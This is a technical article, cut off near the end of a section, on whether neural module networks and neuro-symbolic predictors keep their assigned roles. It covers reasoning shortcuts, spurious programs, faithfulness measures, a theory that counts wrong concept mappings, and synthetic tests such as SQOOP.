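# Do neural modules arranged by explicit programs stay faithful to their assigned roles?

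## How module networks work and what a faithful module is

A neural module network is an AI system that answers a question by running a short program whose instructions are small neural networks. Each of these small networks is called a module and is named for its job, such as `find`, `filter` or `count`. Researchers built the first module networks in the mid-2010s for visual question answering, the task of answering ordinary-language questions about pictures. Most systems for that task were single networks that took in a picture and a question and produced an answer, with no readable steps in between. With a module network, users can see the program and what each module passed to the next. For the question "How many black dogs are there?", the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`.

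The trace explains the answer only if `find` picks out dogs and `filter` removes the ones that are not black. The basic design does not guarantee this, because modules learn their behaviour in training, whatever names people give them, and in most of these systems training scores only the final answer.

### Running a program made of networks

The system uses a parser to turn the question into a program, also called a layout. An executor then connects the modules as the program specifies and runs them on the picture, starting with the innermost.

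In most designs, the modules pass each other a list with one number for each part of the picture. The parts may be grid cells, in which case the list is an attention map, with high values where the relevant objects are. Or they may be boxes that a separate object detector has drawn around likely objects. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) uses boxes, and a module gives the probability that each box belongs in its result. The `find` module takes a word and should give high probabilities to the boxes that match it. `filter` takes such a list and another word, and should keep the boxes that fit both. `relocate` moves from one set of objects to a related one, such as from the dogs to their tongues. `count` turns a list into a number.

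Some modules are simple enough to write out. In *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017), `filter` runs `find` on its own word and, at each position, takes the smaller of that result and the value passed to it. The simplest `count` adds up the probabilities, $\sum_i p_i$, which overcounts when two boxes cover the same dog. This is a reason to want a more flexible `count`, and Subramanian and colleagues also tried one with trained layers and access to the boxes' visual features (vectors that encode what each box looks like). But a `count` with access to the picture can also do part of the work of `find` and `filter`. A module or connection that lets the system reach the answer without the intended steps is called a bypass.

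The training procedure can calculate how a small change in any module's weights would affect the final output, so it can trace an error in the answer back through `count`, `filter` and `find` and adjust all of them at once. Training that scores only the answer is called end-task supervision, while intermediate supervision also scores the outputs of single modules, for example against boxes that people drew around the dogs.

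### Where the programs come from

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) used an off-the-shelf parser to get the grammatical structure of each question, then applied fixed rules to turn that structure into a layout. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" became a network that locates the red shapes, locates the circles, shifts the attention upward from the circles, intersects the two maps and checks whether anything is left. The group trained all the modules together on answers, without specifying what each one should output, and wrote that specialization "arises naturally from the training objective". From the start, the full system also had a bypass, a second network that took only the question and contributed to the answer. This can help when the photograph is bad, since a bear, for example, is probably brown.

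A year later the same group let the system choose its layout. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) generated a few candidate layouts from the question's grammatical parse and trained a scorer to choose among them, rewarding it according to the probability that the resulting network gave to the right answer. They acknowledge in a footnote, more openly than in the earlier paper, that unlike in formal semantics, "the behavior of the primitive functions here is itself unknown".

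Two systems from 2017 learned to write programs without a grammatical parser at test time. Both used CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its makers generated each question from a program, so the correct program, called the gold program, is available for every question. Hu and colleagues first trained their system to imitate expert layouts, then used reinforcement learning to search for better ones. It reached 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with 69.0 percent when it searched from scratch. The system that Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) described in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* reached 95.4 percent with 18,000 gold programs and 96.9 percent with all 700,000.

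Hu's modules pass each other one number per position in the picture. Johnson's modules all have the same generic architecture and pass 128 numbers at each of 14 × 14 positions, which a person has no obvious way to mark as right or wrong. Hu and colleagues wrote that their module names reflect "potential functionality" and that they do not restrict a module's behaviour during training. Johnson and colleagues went further, concluding that their modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

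The evidence for that conclusion was thin. The team showed which image regions influenced the answer in a number of examples, and observed that swapping one module for another (left for right, purple for blue) drastically changed both the regions and the answer. This shows that the modules affect the result and that the system attended to the right objects in the displayed cases, but not that each module does its own job. Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason to doubt that it does. The team trained the system on scenes in which cubes and cylinders had separate colour palettes, with no red cubes, and tested it on scenes with the palettes exchanged. Accuracy fell from 96.6 to 73.7 percent. The team's explanation is that a model that never sees a red cube has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape.

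*Transparency by Design* (2018) returned to modules that pass only attention masks. The reasoning was that later modules would then have to use the masks they receive, so earlier modules would have to make them precise. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) made the layout soft. At every step all the modules run, and the system averages their results using weights assigned by a controller. It keeps intermediate attention maps on a stack. Because the system never has to make a hard choice between modules, ordinary gradient training works without gold programs. Trained without them, it reached 93.0 percent accuracy, compared with 69.0 percent for Hu's 2017 system. After training, the controller put over 98 percent of the weight on a single module at a typical step, so the result behaves much like an ordinary program.

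Human raters found the steps of this system clearer than those of a non-modular competitor. The paper cautions that although a version trained to imitate expert layouts may produce an intuitive layout, "that layout may not actually be how it is solving the problem".

*Explain Before You Answer* (2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, describes how later work moved to language models that call vision tools, and then to single vision-language models that act as agents. A language model prompted to do one named job inside a larger program is also a module, and its name doesn't guarantee that it does that job either.

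### Fixed rules on top of learned concepts

A close relative of the module network confines learning to perception. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network maps the input to named concepts, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving example. The input $x$ is a dashcam image, the concepts $c$ include "pedestrian" and "red light", and the rule $K$ requires the car to stop exactly when at least one of the two is present. In the probabilistic version of the design, the probability of an answer $y$ is the total probability of all the concept combinations that imply it:

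$$p(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K]$$

If the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and the two are independent, the car stops with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, built a system that answers questions about pictures. It parses the question into a program much as a module network does, but its `filter` and `count` are deterministic operations. It learns only the parser, the perception of objects and the meanings of words like "red" or "cube". Each step passes one probability per object to the next.

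Fixed rules cannot take over another part's work, so they remove one way a module network can go wrong, but they do not determine what the concepts mean. Developers usually train the concept predictors on final answers alone, and a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops the car at the right moments. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for this kind of error, in which a network assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still gets the right answers.

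### Three dogs, two of them black

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two black and one brown, and a black chair. The question is how many black dogs there are, and the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. One system's `find` module correctly returns all three dogs, while another's returns only the two black ones.

| Region | `find[dogs]` as intended | `find[dogs]` returning only black dogs | After `filter[black]`, in both systems |
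|---|---|---|---|
| First black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **3** | **2** | **2** |

Both systems correctly answer 2, so end-task supervision on this question does not favor either one. In the second system, `filter` might even have stopped filtering, since nothing is left for it to remove. The second system fails when a new program reuses `find`. "How many dogs are there?" becomes `count(find[dogs])`, and the system answers 2 when the right answer is 3.

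Even though `find` receives only the word "dogs", it could return only black dogs for either of two reasons. If the dogs that the training questions asked about were mostly black, its weights may favour black dogs, and the plain question "How many dogs are there?" then exposes the fault. The vector for the word can also cause the error. Modern language encoders represent each word using its context, so the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can include information about the colour, as Subramanian and colleagues point out for a red car. A module that uses this information may answer the plain question correctly, because the word "black" is gone, and still misreport its step in the original program.

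In one example from Hu's 2017 system, a `find` module meant to locate a red metallic thing also attended to the word "right", which belonged to the following step. Hu and colleagues suggest that the module used this information about the next step to restrict its search to the left half of the image. That would help answer the question, but it goes beyond the role assigned to `find`.

Reusing modules can test whether they are faithful. Mao and colleagues put simple questions such as "How many red objects are there?" to several systems trained on CLEVR. Their own system scored 98.7 percent and Johnson's scored 90.6 percent. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Johnson's system scored only 92.7 percent on CLEVR's regular counting questions, so much of its shortfall may come from trouble with counting rather than with "red".

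### Four claims about one answer

When a module network answers "2", four things can be true or false separately: the answer is correct, the program is correct, the module outputs are correct, and the later steps use those outputs.

A wrong program can still return the right answer. If the picture also contained two cats, `count(find[cats])` would return 2 as well. Researchers in semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into executable programs, call such programs spurious. *From Language to Programs* (2017) gives an example in which a spurious program would teach a parser that "man in the yellow hat" means the man with the red shirt. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) has an example sentence with four candidate programs that all evaluate to the correct "True", although only one expresses the sentence. Where gold programs exist, researchers can check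 directly whether a program is correct. Johnson and colleagues counted exact matches, which if anything undercounts correct programs, since two different programs can be equivalent.

A correct program also doesn't guarantee correct module outputs. The `find` that returns only black dogs, for example, is part of a correct program. A module can also work correctly inside a spurious program, since the `find` in a spurious `count(find[cats])` may locate every cat.

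The claim that later modules use earlier outputs is the easiest to overlook, because an output can be correct and still go unused. If `count` has access to the picture, it can arrive at 2 on its own, whatever `filter` passes to it. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, `find` returned meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but a `count` module with access to the picture still produced the right number, three. Testing whether a later step relies on an earlier one requires changing the earlier output and checking whether the answer changes to match.

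Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Chain* with language models that fill in a structure, such as a grading rubric, before giving a decision. They chose tasks in which the structure fully determines the decision, so changing an item in the rubric should change the score. Across twelve models, the average share of cases in which the decision matched the model's own structure ranged from 29 percent, on checking statements against tables, to 72 percent, on fact-checking claims. On three of the four benchmarks, this average fell by 18 to 23 percentage points when the decision also had to match the structure after an edit. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74 to 16 percent on tracing the execution of code, a task it could presumably solve straight from the code. These figures do not carry over to separately built modules, because in these experiments one model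 wrote both the structure and the decision. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool computed the decision from the structure. That finding probably does carry over, since a `count` module that only adds up its inputs is such a tool.

Subramanian and colleagues introduced module-wise faithfulness, which measures how well each module's output matches what a person would expect from its stated job. The measure does not test whether the network uses those outputs. They supply the gold program during evaluation so that a parser's mistakes do not count against the modules. They found that end-task supervision did not produce faithful modules, even with gold programs.

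### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

The word "faithful" has an older and wider meaning in research on explanations, which partly conflicts with its use for module networks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people, which it can easily do without being faithful. They warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification, and this applies to module networks. They also advise against using human-provided gold labels to evaluate faithfulness, because such labels express what people think the model should do, but module-wise faithfulness depends on these labels.

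The objection is weaker here than against a heat map or a written rationale, because the name `find[dogs]` specifies what the module should do, and we can test this by comparing its output with the dogs in the picture. But the objection is right that a low score is ambiguous. A `find` module gets a low score if it misses a small dog in the background because it is bad at detecting dogs, even though "the system looked for dogs and found these two" accurately describes what happened. That description would be false for a module that leaves out the brown dog because it is also doing the job assigned to `filter`, yet this module can get the same score.

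Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one, and every explanation will be judged unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the inputs. This approach suits modules, since a `find` module may be right about dogs in nearly every picture but unreliable about safety pins. A user who asks only about dogs can accept that.

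## Theory: why correct answers do not fix what a module does

Training does not correct the `find` module that returns only black dogs, because the system's answers are right. Researchers who study neuro-symbolic predictors have developed a theory of this problem that lets them calculate how many wrong interpretations of the concepts are consistent with a given set of rules and training examples. The theory is simplest for these predictors because their rules are fixed, so this section covers them before returning to module networks.

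### Wrong concepts that fit every label

In this theory, the concept extractor $f$ is the network that outputs the concepts, and the inference layer $\beta$ applies the rules to them. Training on final answers adjusts only $f$.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe what an extractor has learned with a map $\alpha$ from the true concepts $g$ to the reported ones. In the simplest case the map is deterministic, so the network reports $\alpha(g)$ whenever the picture contains $g$. A perfect extractor has $\alpha(g) = g$. Any other map is a remapping of the concepts, and it is still optimal if

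$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in the training data.}$$

The picture affects the answer only through the reported concepts, so if the rules give the same answer for those concepts as for the true ones, the loss is the same too. A reasoning shortcut is a remapping that changes the true concepts but leaves the answer the same. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definition, which requires the likelihood of the training answers to be as high as possible. This requirement separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, which longer training or more data of the same sort could fix.

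Shortcuts become possible when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, give the example of two handwritten digits labelled only with their sum, 10. Nine pairs fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The probability of the answer 10 is the total probability of those nine pairs, however the network divides it among them. A network could therefore output (8, 2) for every pair that adds up to 10. It would still have to compute the sum internally, which requires real information about the digits, but the digits it output would usually be wrong.

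### Counting the shortcuts of a digit reader

There are finitely many deterministic remappings, so the number of deterministic shortcuts is a matter of counting:

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\} \; - \; 1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of remappings the network can learn, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the set of concept combinations that occur in training. The term in braces contributes 1 if a remapping gives the right answer on all those combinations and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct map from the count. If $N$ is 0, the task has no deterministic shortcuts.

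Suppose a network that reads single handwritten digits from 0 to 3 is trained on pairs of pictures, labeled only with the sum of the two digits. The same digit reader processes both pictures, so only the value $r(d)$ it outputs for each digit $d$ matters. With four digits and four possible values, there are $4^4 = 256$ possible digit readers.

Suppose the training pairs are (0, 3) and (1, 2), both labeled 3. Then $r(0) + r(3) = 3$ and $r(1) + r(2) = 3$. The value of $r(0)$ can be any of the four digits and determines $r(3)$, and $r(1)$ determines $r(2)$ in the same way. This allows 4 × 4 = 16 digit readers, only one of which is right. Another reads each digit $d$ as $3 - d$.

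| Training pairs | What the new pair forces | Digit readers that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), (1, 2) | – | 16 | 15 |
| The same and (0, 0) | $r(0) = 0$, so $r(3) = 3$ | 4 | 3 |
| The same and (1, 1) | $r(1) = 1$, so $r(2) = 2$ | 1 | 0 |

A million more pictures of a 0 next to a 3 would leave the count at 16. Which new pair is added also matters. If the second row had (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), only two digit readers would fit, the right one and one that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.

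### Pedestrians and red lights

In the driving example, the two yes-or-no concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" make four combinations. The combination with neither present means "go", and the other three mean "stop". To get every answer right, an extractor that can learn any remapping must report "neither" correctly, but it may report each of the three stopping combinations as any of the three. That makes $3^3 = 27$ optimal maps, 26 of them shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues point out that $M$ combinations that share an answer multiply the count by $M^M$.

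One of the 26 reports "red light, no pedestrian" in all three cases. The two concepts have merged, and "red light" now means something like "reason to stop". The car still acts correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light that isn't there as the reason. Extra data helped with the digits but doesn't help here, because the merged concept gives the right answer on all four combinations.

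The harm comes when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same extractor into an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The extractor labels the people on the road as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. A safety check that used the "pedestrian" concept would have the same error.

There is some evidence that this happens with real pictures. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained a predictor on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four driving actions, using only the action labels. Its average F1 score was 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) Even an extractor trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3, so the concepts are hard to recognize and shortcuts don't explain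 the whole distance between 39.4 and 100. They may still explain the gap of about 21 points between the two models.

### The four causes

Marconato and colleagues derive four causes of shortcuts from the formula: the rules, the coverage of the data, the loss, and the family of maps the network can learn.

The rule determines which combinations of concepts share an answer. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a network that gets all the answers right must have the concepts right. The driving rule, $Y = C_1 \text{ or } C_2$, gives the same answer for three of them, so a network can mistake one of those three for another and still answer correctly.

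Coverage determines how many conditions a remapping must meet, as the digit table shows, but even full coverage is often not enough to rule out shortcuts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor on the parity of three bits, with all eight combinations in the training data. The networks received the true bits as input, so they only had to copy them. Yet for each kind of predictor, all 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with every combination present, between 83 and 100 percent of such models had learned one.

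The loss is one cause, because a loss that scores only answers gives all the optimal remappings the same score. Adding a penalty for failing to redraw each picture from the reported digit would eliminate every digit reader that reports the same value for two different digits. Of the 16 readers in the first row of the table, the 8 that are one-to-one would remain, including the reader that takes every digit backwards.

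The family of learnable maps can outweigh everything else. The digit example assumed one digit reader that looks at each picture separately. Now let a single network see both pictures together and report a pair of digits. Even if the training data contains all sixteen pairs, the number of optimal maps is

$$1^1 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 3^3 \cdot 4^4 \cdot 3^3 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 1^1 = 2{,}985{,}984,$$

because the sums from 0 to 6 arise from 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pairs. With the separate digit reader, the same data leaves exactly one. In the parity and digit experiments, too, the shortcuts disappeared once the team built the extractor so that each reported concept could depend only on its own true concept. The driving example would also have no shortcuts if the red-light output could depend only on red lights and the pedestrian output only on pedestrians. However, both outputs come from a network that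 sees the whole street, and it is hard to impose that restriction on an ordinary photograph.

### What can accuracy guarantee?

In general, there is not even a bound on concept error that shrinks as answer error shrinks. Yang and colleagues (2024) proved the relevant theorem, which Marconato and colleagues restate in their overview. It uses knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a training label rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half of the labels are "stop", the knowledge complexity is 2. The highest possible value is 3, which would mean that every label leaves a single combination.

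Whenever knowledge complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can learn any map, some extractor has zero loss on the answers and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts. The concept loss can be this large because the theorem measures it by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An ordinary error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The theorem proves only that such an extractor exists, not that training would find it.

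Restricting the extractor makes a positive result possible. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied problems in which one shared extractor processes each of $k$ inputs separately, as the digit reader does with $k = 2$. They call a rule $k$-unambiguous if $k$ copies of one concept value never give the same answer as $k$ copies of another. Addition is 2-unambiguous because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 are all different. The parity of two bits is not, because 00 and 11 both have parity 0, and a reader that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 always gets the right answer. The parity of three bits is 3-unambiguous because 000 has parity 0 and 111 has parity 1, and the same misreading makes every answer wrong.

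If the rule is $k$-unambiguous, then as the answer error goes to zero, the concept error is at most of the order of

$$(\text{answer error})^{1/k}.$$

The root appears because the answer may still be correct unless the misreading happens on all $k$ inputs at once. Suppose the extractor misreads a share $\varepsilon$ of the pictures of some digit, always as the same wrong digit. If the pictures are independent, it misreads $k$ of them together with frequency about $\varepsilon^k$, and the condition guarantees a wrong answer only in that case. The bound is therefore weak for problems with many inputs. With an answer error of 1 percent and constants ignored, it allows a concept error of 10 percent for two inputs and 63 percent for ten. The number of training examples the theorem requires also grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^k$ for a target concept error $\varepsilon$.

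The result also depends on which pairs appear in training. Although addition is 2-unambiguous, 16 digit readers fit the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2). The argument works only if training includes pairs of equal digits, which are the pairs that determined the digit reader in the table.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint problem. The unknowns are the values the network assigns, $r(0)$ to $r(3)$ in the digit case, and each labelled pair contributes an equation. Any solution other than the intended one is a shortcut. The paper uses the same two equations as the first row of the table and focuses on the 8 one-to-one solutions.

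Takemura and colleagues' main observation is that shortcuts come from symmetries in the constraints. Swapping the values 1 and 2 leaves $r(1) + r(2) = 3$ true, so the swap turns the intended solution into another valid one. A quick test is to try every swap of two values; the task passes if no swap produces a new solution. They prove that a task with no one-to-one shortcuts must pass this test, but that passing does not rule them out. Their counterexample has three outputs, each of which must be one more than the previous one, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all work, so rotating all three values gives a new solution even though swapping any two breaks the rule.

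They also show that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so a method that is fast on every set of rules is very unlikely to exist. Their solver still took less than a second on each of eight typical benchmarks, the largest with 21 outputs, although it reached its limit of 10,000 solutions on four of them. Requiring a one-to-one mapping eliminated the shortcuts on two of the eight.

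The symmetries in this analysis relabel values in the same way at every output. This is natural for digits but awkward when one output is a colour and another a shape. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) examines a benchmark rule with 12 solutions, which requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material. When Xu padded the lists of values to equal length so that a shared relabelling could apply, the symmetries failed to connect 91 percent of the pairs of solutions, and which shapes counted as interchangeable depended on their order in a configuration file. When each output had its own relabelling, the symmetries connected every pair.

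Xu then trained predictors on arithmetic with handwritten digits and looked for cases where they misread digits but still gave the right answer. There were 94 cases over ten training runs, all involving a product of zero. The analysis had predicted this, since misreading a digit that is multiplied by zero leaves the product unchanged. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. But these were only 94 cases among 40,000 evaluations, and most look like ordinary misreadings that the zero happened to hide. Independent errors at the models' own error rates would produce 6.2 cases per run, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed. At twelve other answer values, the symmetries and the architecture both allowed shortcuts, but none occurred. The number of possible shortcuts therefore poorly predicts what training will produce.

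### Which solution does gradient descent reach?

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) ask when training leads a module to rely only on the part of the data that its job requires. They use deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, because an exact formula then describes the course of training.

In the simplest datasets, each example is an object with three binary features (large or small, square or circle, red or blue) and a unique index. Some of the outputs depend on the features, and others identify the individual object. A network can produce the feature-based outputs by using the features, which would carry over to new objects, or by memorizing what goes with each index, which would not. Both methods fit the training data. Learning the feature part alone requires only three suitably different examples, whereas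 learning the full mapping requires all eight.

Training strengthens a few patterns that link inputs to outputs. The strength $\pi$ of each pattern at time $t$ is

$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right) e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial strength, $\delta$ measures how much the pattern varies in the inputs, $\lambda$ measures how strongly it correlates with the outputs, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The strength rises from $\pi_0$ to $\lambda/\delta$, and it rises sooner when $\lambda$ is large. For one dataset in the paper, the three values of $\lambda$ work out at 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22. The pattern with the largest value draws on both features and index, and it feeds both kinds of output. An undivided network therefore learns the mixed pattern first and never untangles it. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this happens for every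 dataset in their family, even though a clean solution exists.

Dividing the network helps only if the division is exact. When the outputs were split between two modules but both modules received all the inputs, the index still influenced the feature-based outputs. When the inputs were split as well, the feature module specialized. Putting even some of the object-specific outputs in the wrong group removed the benefit.

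A similar effect occurred in an ordinary, non-linear image network. The network received three handwritten digits side by side and had to output both the separate digits and the whole number, as one of 1,000 classes. When the two tasks shared layers, the whole-number task hindered the network from learning the digits. Only a network with separate layers for the two tasks read the digits well in new pictures.

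For module networks, Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that should learn "red". If many of the red things in the training pictures carry a Ferrari logo, the module may learn to detect the logo instead, and it will then detect the wrong feature when a program uses it to find a red ball. This problem differs from the merging of pedestrians and red lights because more varied pictures would expose it.

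The theorem is probably stricter than practice requires. In these datasets the index always predicts the right output on the training examples, so training can lead any module that receives it to rely on it. Training is much less likely to make a module rely on irrelevant information that lacks this correlation. But module networks do leak information that correlates with the answer. For example, the `find` module attended to the word "right" from the next step, and a word vector for "dogs" also carried "black". These cases suggest that the modules are often separate only in the network's diagram, although Jarvis and colleagues describe module networks as fully partitioned.

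### From fixed rules to modules that pass soft values

The basic argument also applies to module networks, because it needs only two internal settings that give the same answers, and the two versions of `find[dogs]` do. The lesson about coverage applies too. The question "How many dogs are there?" exposes a faulty `find`, just as the pair (0, 0) exposes a faulty digit reader, because its program has no later `filter` to hide the error. Each new program that reuses a module adds a condition the module must meet, provided the module behaves the same way in every program, which context-dependent word vectors can prevent.

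The count of deterministic shortcuts is less reliable once modules pass probabilities. For predictors based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that a mixture of optimal remappings is also optimal. They proved too that no other optima exist if each picture has definite concepts and each combination of concepts has one answer. Under those conditions, removing the deterministic shortcuts also removes the mixed ones.

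A network that predicts its concepts independently cannot represent every such mixture. Suppose it gives a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.5 each. The probability of stopping is then only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so training pushes the network towards a probability of 1 for at least one of them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the result as a commitment to one of the indistinguishable combinations without any evidence for it. Intermediate probabilities therefore do not show that the network represents the ambiguity.

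Ruling out deterministic shortcuts rules out all shortcuts only if the method of computing answers from concepts has a property that Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call extremality. Blending two concept combinations that lead to different answers must never produce an answer as confident as the unblended ones do. Probabilistic logic has this property, but a `count` module that adds up probabilities does not. If each of the four regions in the dog picture gets a probability of 0.5, the sum is exactly 2, the right answer, although `find` and `filter` have not determined whether any region counts. Under probabilistic logic, the chance that exactly two of the four regions count would be 6/16, or 0.375, and training would penalize that low probability. Training with a plain sum and a loss on the number does not penalize the 0.5s.

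The assumption of fixed rules is false for most module networks, because the later modules also learn. Suppose the adder is trained, and the backwards digit reader reports $3 - a$ and $3 - b$. An adder that computes 6 minus the sum of its inputs still outputs $a + b$. Both modules are wrong, but the system's answers are always correct. Any one-to-one relabelling of the four digits works if the adder can learn a matching table, so 24 digit readers fit the training data even when it contains all sixteen pairs. With a fixed adder, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) were enough to leave only one reader. Marconato and colleagues expected in 2023 that shortcuts would also occur in systems that learn concepts and rules together, and Bortolotti and colleagues later analysed such cases as joint reasoning shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues do not analyse systems without explicit constraints.

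The theory also assumes that the answer depends on the picture only through the concepts, and a bypass breaks this assumption. If the adder can read the pictures directly, all 256 digit readers are optimal.

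## Synthetic tasks where the right role of each module is known

The theory gives the number of wrong roles that fit a set of training data, but Xu's experiments suggest that training produces only some of them. Artificial tasks are well suited to finding out which, because researchers who generate every picture and question know what steps a system should take. They can also leave out of training the examples that would expose a wrong step.

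Most of these studies still infer the modules' roles from how well the system answers new kinds of questions, or from which module handles which inputs, rather than checking what the modules output.

### One partner for each letter

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task called SQOOP (Spatial Queries on Object Pairs). Each picture contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question is about the relation between two of them, such as "Is there an A to the left of a B?" There are 5,040 possible questions (36 × 35 × 4), since there are 36 symbols and four relations (left of, right of, above and below), and the two symbols in a question are always different. Both symbols always appear in the picture. When the answer in the example is no, the A is to the left of some other symbol and some other symbol is to the left of the B, so a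 system has to find both the A and the B to be sure of the answer.

In the hardest version, each left-hand symbol has only one right-hand partner in training. If A's partner is B, the training questions cover A and B in all four relations, but not whether an A is to the left of a C. There are 144 training questions and 4,896 test questions. Every version has a million training examples, or about 7,000 pictures per question in this one, so the system gets plenty of practice with every symbol but is never asked about the other pairs during training. Easier versions give each left-hand symbol 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners.

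The module networks had three modules, one for each symbol and one for the relation. The team connected them in three ways:

| Layout | Program for "A left of B" | Modules that receive the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | `left(find[A], find[B])` | `find[A]` and `find[B]` |
| Chain | `left(find[B](find[A]))` | `find[A]` |
| Chain with shortcuts | `left(find[B](find[A]))` | All three |

The tree made almost no errors on any version. Chains did barely better than guessing on the hardest version, and they failed badly even with 18 partners per symbol. But they made few errors when training included every question. Chains with shortcuts did much better than plain chains but not nearly as well as trees.

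Bahdanau and colleagues also tested general-purpose networks. MAC, which repeats an attention-guided cell twelve times, had an error rate of 13.67 percent on the hardest version. FiLM, an image network whose layers are rescaled according to the question, had an error rate of 34.73 percent. Both had error rates below 1 percent when training covered all the questions.

The chain probably fails because of what `find[A]` has to pass on. Only `find[A]` receives the picture, so its output must include the position of every symbol that a later module might need. In training, that symbol is always B. If `find[A]` learns to pass on only the positions of A and B, the chain can't answer a question about A and C. This would also explain why giving the later modules the picture helped.

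The tree also allows a similar fault. Since A's partner in training is always B, `find[A]` could output the positions of both, and the relation module could ignore `find[B]`. This would fit all the training questions but fail on new pairs. The tree's success on new pairs is therefore good evidence that training did not produce this fault.

It is weaker evidence about what the `find` modules do output. If both output mirrored positions and the relation module swapped left and right, every answer would still be correct, as with the backwards digit reader and its matching adder. Reading the modules' outputs would not reveal the mirroring, because the modules used on SQOOP, like Johnson's, pass each other blocks of features.

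The tree's success also depended on the other symbols in the picture. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) made a version with only the two symbols from the question, so that in training each symbol appeared with just one other. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 84 percent for one type of module and from 99.96 to 88.5 percent for another. With only two symbols present, a module can find the A by finding whatever isn't a B, and training doesn't penalize this.

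### Letting the system choose its layout

The tree layout came from people who knew the task. To see whether training could find it, Bahdanau and colleagues built a network that runs the same modules both as a tree and as a chain and averages the answers:

$$p(\text{yes}) = p(\text{tree})\,p(\text{yes} \mid \text{tree}) + p(\text{chain})\,p(\text{yes} \mid \text{chain})$$

Training adjusts $p(\text{tree})$ along with the modules. The team tried three starting values for $p(\text{tree})$ and two module designs. Residual modules have separate weights for each word, while Find modules share their weights and use the word only to rescale features. Each entry below is an average over five runs.

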